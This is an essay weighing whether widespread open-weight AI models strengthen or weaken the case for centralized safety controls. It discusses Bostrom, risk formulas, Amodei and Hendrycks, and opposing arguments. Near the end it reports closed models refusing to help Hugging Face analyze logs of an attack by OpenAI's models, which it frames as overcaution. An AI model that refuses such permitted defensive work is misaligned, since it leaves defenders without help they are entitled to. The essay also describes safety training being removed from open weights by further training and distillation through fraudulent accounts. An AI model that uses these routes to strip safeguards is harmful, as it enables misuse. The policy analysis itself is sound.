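# Does Cheap, Widespread AI Capability Weaken or Strengthen the Case for Centralized Safety Controls?

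## How AI capabilities spread and what centralized control means

Centralized control of artificial intelligence means safety measures that work because a few developers, suppliers or governments can refuse, monitor or withdraw user accounts, models or shipments of computer chips. Such control was simpler when a handful of companies ran every capable model on their own machines. Models that can help with hacking or biology are becoming cheap, and anyone can download and alter many of them. Some people conclude that central control has become more necessary, others that it has become futile or harmful, and others that it is mainly useful as a way to gain time.

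Much of the disagreement goes back to what an AI model physically is. A large language model, such as the ones behind Claude or GPT, is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model can predict text and then write it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) likens the numbers to dials. Anyone with a copy of the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

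### Closed services and downloads

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users send it requests through an app or a programming interface (an API) and receive only its answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from systems that no outsider can use, through APIs that let customers retrain a model to a limited extent, to models whose weights, training data and code are all published. The important distinction for control is whether outsiders can download the weights.

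"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. These omissions make a model much harder for scientists to reproduce but hardly hinder its misuse.

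In late 2026, the strongest closed models include Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 series. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In early November, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real working sessions, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

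A closed developer controls all access to its model, and most safeguards (measures in or around a model meant to stop harmful use) depend on that control. The developer can monitor traffic for signs of an attack, screen requests and answers with smaller programs called classifiers, and ban accounts. When somebody finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it for all users at once, and if the fix fails it can withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently removes all of these options. A published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this by training the model further.

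Some obstacles to misuse remain after a model's release. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misusers, but not to determined ones who find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but users don't have to install it. Licence terms are even less effective. Meta's prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

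Closed services don't catch all misuse either. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observe that a request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. And many users want open weights because the developer no longer controls the model. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can alter or retire the version the hospital relies on.

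### Routes by which a capability spreads

Open release is the most visible way AI capabilities spread. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were posted on Hugging Face in November for anyone to deploy. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026). Since one user can download many times, this figure is a better measure of how freely the files circulate than of how many people have them. Meta tried in 2023 to restrict its first LLaMA model to approved users, and Kapoor and colleagues use the episode to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce once the weights leave the developer.

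A closed model can also leak some of its ability through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the replies. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach, so the accounts would not have stood out by volume alone.

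It is unclear how much of open models' progress comes from distillation. In July 2026, US officials alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling an American model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Stricter checks on customers of closed models would slow the spread of capabilities if open models owe much of their progress to distillation, but would mostly inconvenience those customers if they owe little to it.

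Capability also spreads through lower prices, even when the rules on who may use which model stay the same. AISI measures hacking skill partly on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. A long run on one of these, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek run was less successful, however, as its model got less far into the network. The comparison is fairer on the shorter tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro solved every time, where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of about 45. The discount is smaller among the most capable models. Mozilla put the best open model in September 2026 at 60% of the price of the leading closed model.

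An open-weight model can become more capable after its release, because anyone with enough data and computing power can train it further. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages this way, starting from Alibaba's Qwen. A more worrying case comes from Moonshot AI, whose *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training on practical tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81% and a version whose training data still included material on cyberattacks solved 90.5%. Moonshot has hardware and staff that a criminal group lacks, so these results do not mean that anyone could have done the same with K3. Still, a government that tested K3's safety in July would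 have learned little about what its weights could become by October.

The remaining route is theft, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable state attackers, and some fixes, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years. A thief would get the most powerful models and have no obligation to keep their safeguards.

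### What it takes to run a large model

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not everyone can run it at home. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the file is 5.6 terabytes; compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces it to about 1.4 terabytes, as 问舟 calculates. Only about 104 billion parameters are active at any one step, which reduces computation, but the whole file has to fit in fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes, about one forty-fourth of what the compressed file needs. Eight of Nvidia's B300 data-center processors, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold it. That is within reach of a university, a mid-sized company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

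Anyone without a private cluster can rent computing power from cloud companies, which will run an open-weight model for any paying customer. This is why AISI could quote prices in dollars per run. Renting restores a little of the oversight that was lost when the model was released, while running it on a private cluster does not. A hosting company knows which model its customers are using and, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, could work with the developer to watch for misuse.

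Small open models, by contrast, can run anywhere. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. How widespread a capability is therefore depends on the size of the smallest model that has it and on the user's skill. Kapoor and colleagues list both skill and computing power as barriers that remain after a model is released.

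### Where central control can act

One place to apply controls is model development. A government can require tests before a developer trains or publishes a powerful model, and a developer can decide what goes into the training data. Moonshot voluntarily removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data before release, so every downloaded copy started out with less skill at cyberattacks.

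Controls can also apply to access, meaning who may use a model and for what. On a closed service, these include identity checks, filters, account bans and regional restrictions. Other rules govern who may receive a model at all. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a proposal from China's commerce ministry that would require approval before developers share frontier models abroad, although the draft would approve open-source technology automatically. It also describes a US order that bars DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Such an order restricts what agencies buy but does not remove existing copies of the weights.

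The third place is outside the models, at chokepoints where only a few suppliers provide something an attacker or a developer needs. Someone who wants to make a virus from a genetic sequence may have to order synthetic DNA, and the supplier can screen the order regardless of which model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. For developers, the chokepoint is chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that the shortage makes open release more attractive to Chinese laboratories because other companies can then run the models on their own hardware. The chip restrictions may therefore have contributed to the loss of control over access to models, though Chan does not think they explain the laboratories' whole strategy.

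It is disputed whether the chip controls held. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official alleged Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the allegation is true, the controls failed to keep banned chips from Moonshot; otherwise, the laboratory came close to the frontier with what it could lawfully get despite the restrictions. Neither possibility would establish how much sooner K3 would have appeared without the controls.

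### Uplift and marginal risk

Arguments over whether a model is dangerous often rely on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. The direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which researchers give one group the model and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and compare results. If 20% of the internet group finished a laboratory procedure and 30% of the model group did, the uplift would be ten percentage points. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists such trials among the three main methods of testing for misuse, along with automated tests and expert attempts to provoke harmful behavior.

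Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues made it central to the debate about open models. Their six-step procedure is to name the threat and the attacker, establish the risk that exists without open models, establish the defenses that exist, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In early 2024, they applied the procedure themselves and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The finding on software assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and it depends much more on that assumption now than it did then.

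Releasing a model that gives large uplift can carry little marginal risk if an equally good model is already free. The marginal risk depends on which model the release is compared with, and people choose different ones. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's exploit test. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already available, scored 85.7%, so on that test the new release added nothing. Compared with K3, which is three months older, it added almost 48 points. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each acceptable compared with the one before, can add up to a large increase in total risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, since it does not weigh the benefits, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

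### Two questions in one

The spread of AI can strengthen and weaken the case for central control at the same time. It can increase the need for control by increasing the harm that a working control would prevent, while making control less effective by reducing the share of that harm it can still prevent.

The spread of AI capability can raise the expected harm and still make a control less valuable, if the control becomes much less effective. Let *H* be the expected harm without the control and *f* the fraction of that harm the control would prevent. The control's value is then *H* × *f*, before subtracting its downsides. Suppose spread raises *H* from 10 to 40 and cuts *f* from 0.8 to 0.1. The control's value falls from 8 to 4, even though the expected harm has quadrupled. If *f* fell only to 0.3, the value would rise to 12. These numbers are invented, and it is debatable whether spread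 raises *H* at all, because defenders get the same models as attackers.

The fraction *f* also differs greatly from one control to another. It is close to zero for a ban on user accounts once the model is on thousands of private machines. It may be high for the same ban on a stronger model that is still closed, until an open-weight model catches up. AISI put that delay at four to seven months for hacking skills in mid-2026. For the screening of DNA orders, *f* barely depends on who has which model.

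## The argument that wider access makes control more necessary

The case for more control starts from how much harm one person could do. A technology that lets a single user kill thousands of people can endanger the world even if almost all of its users are harmless. Each additional user slightly raises the chance of an attack, so an effective control is worth more when millions of people have the technology than when a few hundred do.

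### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known version of this argument. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

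In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons. If the simple materials had been enough, Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have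 destroyed many cities, and he calls this the optimistic scenario.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that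 it is false.

The more damage a weapon can do, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might well survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilization would probably end within a few years. Biology comes up so often in arguments about AI partly because a biological weapon could remain fairly hard to make and still be intolerable, since one success might be enough.

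Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds that none works in every case. Ending all research would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails when other people rediscover the secret, and control of materials fails when the materials are everywhere. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to impose it on states that refuse, since a pandemic could start in any of them. He sketches an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or under 1% of world output.

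He also lists narrower measures for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. These protect against fewer dangers but do not require anyone to watch the whole population.

Bostrom mentions AI mainly as one of several possible black balls and as a surveillance tool. His argument is relevant to open-weight models because dangerous recipes are difficult partly due to a shortage of expertise. A model that supplied this expertise would make the recipes easier for everyone who had the model.

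### How risk grows with the number of people

A short calculation shows why the number of people matters. Let *N* be the number of people who hold a capability, *q* the chance that any one of them attempts mass harm in a given year, and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. One person then causes a disaster in a given year with probability *qp*, and does not with probability 1 − *qp*. If people act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − *qp*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The yearly risk is what is left:

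1 − (1 − *qp*)ᴺ

If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, there will be one attempt a year on average. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If 1% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success is about 1% a year and 9.5% over a decade. If 10% succeed, it is about 9.5% a year and 63% over a decade. In both cases, 99.9999% of the people make no attempt in a typical year.

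When the risk is small, it is approximately *N* × *q* × *p*, so doubling any of the three roughly doubles it. A single release can multiply *N* within days, while the motives behind *q* change much more slowly.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a formula of the same form, with a single yearly probability in place of *q* and *p*, to estimate how long civilizations last. For *N*, he used the roughly 180,000 people who had authored at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assigns each of them a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, which gives a median survival time of 3.8 years. With 2,755 people or organizations, the median is 251 years. Sotos meant his count to represent people who could exploit some technique that nobody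 has discovered yet, not people who could already end civilization, so the 3.8 years is not a forecast. The comparison does show how directly survival time in this model depends on the number of capable people.

Different controls reduce different terms. Keeping a model's weights private, protecting them from theft and checking customers' identities all reduce *N*. The threat of prison reduces *q*. Filters on a model's answers, screening of DNA orders, vaccines, patched software and police who interrupt an attack all reduce *p*. A tenfold cut in any one term lowers the 9.5% in the example to about 1%.

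The benefit is much smaller when successful attacks are very likely anyway. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from black-ball weapons by only 5% or 10%, because the destructiveness of such a weapon, and therefore the number of attackers needed, is very uncertain. Similarly, in the formula, if ten successful attacks are expected each year, halving *q* reduces that to five, but the chance of at least one falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

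A cut in *N* can also leave the risk unchanged, because the effect of an access control depends on whom it keeps out. Suppose a service with a million users introduces an identity check, and 900,000 users who would never have attacked anyone leave because it is inconvenient. *N* falls by 90%, but all the would-be attackers are among the remaining 100,000 users, so *q* is ten times as high for them and the risk is the same. A check that excluded a few hundred people responsible for half of all attempts would halve the risk while barely changing *N*.

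### Amodei's case for controls without a ban

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter in support of open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called the ones without dangerous capabilities a public good.

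Amodei thinks that open-weight models can carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, since nobody can monitor or recall them. But he objects to the ban because it would keep out legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be terrorists or criminals. In the formula, these are users whose *q* is close to zero.

He supports three other measures. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a laboratory build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. And all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment is whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

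Amodei intends the testing to address misuse directly. The measures on chips and distillation mainly address a different danger, which he ranks higher, that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes its models. Chip controls would reduce misuse by private attackers only indirectly, by making it harder to train models that American law cannot reach.

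Biology is Amodei's main example of a field where wider access may favor attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, while defense takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use, as a comparison. The open letter held that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants models tested before release to settle the question.

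A mandatory test does little unless the developer must fix or withhold a model that fails. If nobody can remove an open-weight model's dangerous ability, that requirement would amount to a ban on publishing the model. So Amodei's position allows for blocking particular open releases, although he opposes banning them as a class. The tests would also have to be global, as he acknowledges, because a single country that let its developers publish untested models could supply everyone else. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it would be in danger too.

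Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and open-weight models compete with them at lower prices. Amodei responds to the charge of self-interest by acknowledging that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but he says this has never been his goal. His response is convincing about the ban, which he opposes, but less so about limits on chips and distillation, because both would slow the Chinese laboratories that undercut Anthropic's prices. The tests would also apply to Anthropic, and he would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. In any case, whether biology favors attackers does not depend on who benefits from the answer, and other people can investigate it without trusting Anthropic.

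### Keeping capabilities from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is more explicit about which open releases it would forbid. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Their model is the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They argue that superpowers can deter each other with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can do.

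Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls at three points. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would protect their weights and research from theft. Closed services would refuse dangerous requests, but give verified customers such as virologists the sensitive help their work requires. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any of these barriers to stop every attempt, and recommend combining several.

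Their most important proposal for open-weight models is an international red line against publishing the weights of a model that equals an expert virologist. They think public release of such a model could be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons and could download the model directly. They would therefore secure AI laboratories against terrorists and disloyal staff, but not against the best state spies, because keeping those spies out could take years and might drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

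Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it is defense-dominant, meaning that equal access helps defenders more than attackers. They would restrict it if it is offense-dominant (equal access helps attackers more) and potentially catastrophic. They count engineered pathogens as offense-dominant because an outbreak grows while scientists are still looking for a cure. They say the same of attacks on power grids and water systems, where software can go unpatched for years because the system cannot stop running or the software's maker no longer exists. Software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. If a field they consider offense-dominant turns out to favor defenders, their rule would support open release there.

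The comparison with uranium also works better for controls on chips than for controls on model weights. A chip, like a kilogram of uranium, is a physical object that an inspector can count. Model weights are information that can be copied, so one leak is enough to defeat the controls. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this when they compare published weights to a published bioweapon "cookbook". Their red line therefore has to hold for every developer that reaches the threshold, in every country. They hope countries will cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States did when it helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. They also grant that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and mainly gives governments time to prepare.

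### Why supporters want to start early

An inspector can fairly easily supervise a model that only three companies can train. But better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for a given ability. If the cost of training a model halved every year (a hypothetical rate), a $100 million project would cost about $100,000 after ten years. The inspector would then have to watch a vast number of companies and quite a few individuals.

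*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post by a writer who works on limiting AI proliferation, concludes that the more proliferation a society allows early, "the more invasive and ineffective enforcement becomes". This argument gives people who dislike surveillance a reason to support early control of developers, because the alternative is controlling everybody later.

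Bostrom's related reason for starting early is that a surveillance system like the one he describes would take many years to build and international agreements can take decades, whereas the warning before an attack might last only days. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency.

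Early control helps only if it works in the meantime. Supervising American developers has little effect on *N* if Chinese developers publish models that are nearly as good. And if falling costs let thousands of groups train a dangerous model in ten years, supervising three companies today only postpones the invasive enforcement, unless whoever is ahead uses the lead to stop everyone else. The same forum post's writer accepts this. He or she expects the United States and China to nationalize the leading laboratories, and thinks they might take over the AI supply chain and keep other countries, companies and individuals from building anything comparable.

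### How often people try, and how often they succeed

The most uncertain inputs to the argument are *q* and *p*. Attempts to cause mass death with biology have been rare, but this is less reassuring than it seems. If the risk of a disaster were 1% a year, the chance of thirty years without one would be about 74%. If the risk were 9.5% a year, the chance would be only 5%. Thirty quiet years are therefore good evidence that the annual risk was below 9.5%, but almost no evidence that it was below 1%. They are even weaker evidence about the risk in a future where many more people have the capability.

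Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put realistic estimates into a similar calculation, considering only individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He estimated that about 89,000 people could do so today. Depending on their education, between 0.01 and 0.3 per million of them would put at least a month's effort into it in a given year, and one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. This gives a 0.15% annual risk of such an epidemic. He then supposed that AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In that scenario, the number of capable people rises to 981,000 and the annual risk to about 1%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts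 and five people with strong forecasting records, gave a median risk estimate of 0.6% for the same scenario.

Righetti's *N* in the AI scenario is almost the million used in the illustrative example, and his 1% matches the example's lower result, but his attempt and success rates are different. His figures imply that roughly one capable person in 20 million makes an attempt in a given year, which is twenty times rarer than in the example, and that 20% of attempts succeed instead of 1%. So the argument can hold even if attempts are very rare, provided that the people who try are competent.

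*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, had similar results. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of skill. Righetti took some of his inputs from this survey, so the two estimates are not independent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their risk estimates after seeing the results of a laboratory trial of AI help.

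Multiplying *q* by *p* is also valid only if the wish to attack and the ability to succeed are unrelated. If the people who want to kill on a large scale are mostly disorganized, the average success rate overstates the danger, and Righetti cites research finding that many lone terrorists are incompetent. But wider access could raise *q* along with *p*, because a model that makes an attack look feasible may tempt people who would otherwise have given up or bought a gun. Righetti allows for this by doubling the attempt rate among science graduates in his AI scenario, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Sotos adds that a low average would not prevent catastrophe if even one person were both able and certain to end civilization, however peaceful everyone else was.

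Attempts may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI-made attack plans always work and a 90% chance that they never do. The average *p* is still 10%. But with one attempt expected each year, the risk over a decade is about 10% instead of 63%, because plans that fail once will fail every time. In this case, the simple formula overstates the risk over long periods. However, a first success would show every other would-be attacker that the plans work.

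### The danger of the remedy

One can accept all of these numbers and still reject Bostrom's remedy. A police force that can stop any determined individual can also stop any dissident, and a world government under bad rulers might never allow a rival to show that life could be better. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. Bostrom himself describes a surveillance system on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism", and such a system is a risk even if its builders never intend to impose totalitarian rule.

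Bostrom has several replies. Engineers could design the system so that it runs only when several independent parties agree, and so that each official sees only the information needed for a decision. A system built carefully in a calm period might also keep a frightened government from throwing together a worse one after an attack, and so make tyranny less likely. And some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the alternative is devastation. The second reply works only if mass surveillance is likely to come anyway, which Bostrom presents as a possibility but does not try to prove. He treats the world's vulnerability as one reason to build such a system, to be weighed against other considerations, and does not say whether the world should build it.

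The forum post's writer is less worried about concentrated power, arguing that advanced AI would make the world so rich that a few altruists among the rulers could keep everyone comfortable at trivial expense. One commenter replied that many people enjoy power over others more than they enjoy being kind, and that ordinary people gained political weight when firearms let a peasant shoot a knight. On this view, it is good that small groups can hurt strong ones. The reply raises a serious point about rulers' motives, but firearms are a poor guide to biological weapons, because a pandemic virus can't be aimed at particular people and would kill the powerless along with the powerful.

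The objection from tyranny is much weaker against narrow controls. Testing a few dozen models or screening DNA orders does not put government cameras in every home, and Bostrom suggests that anyone who wanted to act on his argument might begin with limited steps like these. But these measures also offer limited protection, because once a model that can help a novice obtain a pandemic virus is on the internet, supporters of control would have to rely on the remaining physical obstacles, defenses such as vaccines, and watching people.

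## The argument that wider access makes control less defensible

Opponents of central control agree with its supporters that nobody can take back a published model. They conclude that rules on access mostly burden people who were never a threat, and that governments should concentrate on making society harder to attack. They give four reasons: access rules may be futile once an equivalent model is free to download, defenders may need the tools that attackers have, dependence on a few closed providers may be fragile, and whoever controls access to powerful AI gains power over everyone else. These arguments often appear together but support different policies, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

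### The open letter and its signatories

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Amodei answered in July 2026, bases its argument mainly on the needs of defenders and the fragility of closed providers. It is dated July 24, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes it as an attempt to counter any US government move to ban or limit open-weight models.

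The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose a prohibition. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

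Many of the signatories would profit from wider access. Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run their own models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers to run them. Companies that only use AI want it to be cheap. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Google and OpenAI are partial exceptions, since both sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) remarked that their signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which all three depend. But signing required little of them, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite position, so neither side's commercial motives settle who is right.

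### Rules that bind only the people who obey them

If a government bans an open-weight model, a hospital will comply, but a gang that extorts money from hospitals will ignore the ban and needs only a copy of the file. The ban therefore takes the model away from the defender and leaves it with the attacker. An identity check on a closed service has a similar problem once a free model is just as good, because criminals can use the free model while honest customers still have to show their passports. Such controls prevent almost no harm but still burden the people who comply.

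In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), an AI researcher at fast.ai, made an early version of this argument against proposals to license the developers of the most powerful models. He expected people to get around licensing by stealing or leaking model weights, or by spending the $100 million or so that a leading model then cost to train. He also thought volunteers could pool their home computers, since gaming graphics cards can train models too. To prevent that, governments would have to monitor personal computers, which he considered far worse than the problem they were trying to solve.

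Capable models did spread, but mostly because companies chose to publish them. The leading open-weight models come from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which trained them in data centers. Access rules are therefore less permanently futile than Howard's argument implies, because these few companies could stop publishing. The Chinese government could also stop them, although its draft export rules would automatically approve open-source technology.

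Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that tries to limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI, including licensing, export controls and bans on open weights. They argue that governments would need ever harsher measures to keep such a policy working, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they ask supporters of control where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict where AI researchers can move.

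Supporters of early control also expect AI to get cheaper, but they hope that starting early will make harsh measures unnecessary. If early control only delays the spread of AI, a government will eventually have to adopt those measures or give up on controlling it.

There are precedents both for loosening controls and for tightening them. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read encrypted messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But Narayanan and Kapoor also mention dynamite, whose wide use by terrorists led Americans to accept more government surveillance. The encryption case supports looser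 controls only for technologies that, like encryption, mainly protect people, so it is weak evidence about a model that could help someone make a virus.

Showing that a control is futile does not show that publishing a model is harmless. If a free model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, identity checks on closed services would be pointless, and releasing the model would still have been a disaster. Futility gives a government a reason not to adopt a rule, but a developer can use it to excuse a release only if someone else has already published, or certainly will publish, an equivalent model. If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would have changed little, even though they could have changed a great deal by all holding back.

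The argument also applies only to models that have a downloadable equivalent. By the time an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, the closed model's developer may have a stronger model to protect. Access control can therefore still restrict who uses the newest capabilities, even when it is useless for restricting last year's.

### What defenders need

According to the argument from parity, a restriction does active harm, rather than just wasting effort as in the futility argument, because defenders lose a tool that attackers keep. For example, if developers train a model to refuse to look for flaws in software, the engineers who maintain that software lose its help, while a determined attacker can train another model. Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026, when it tried to analyze the logs of an attack by OpenAI's models. The closed models it tried refused, so it used open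 models instead, Axios reported.

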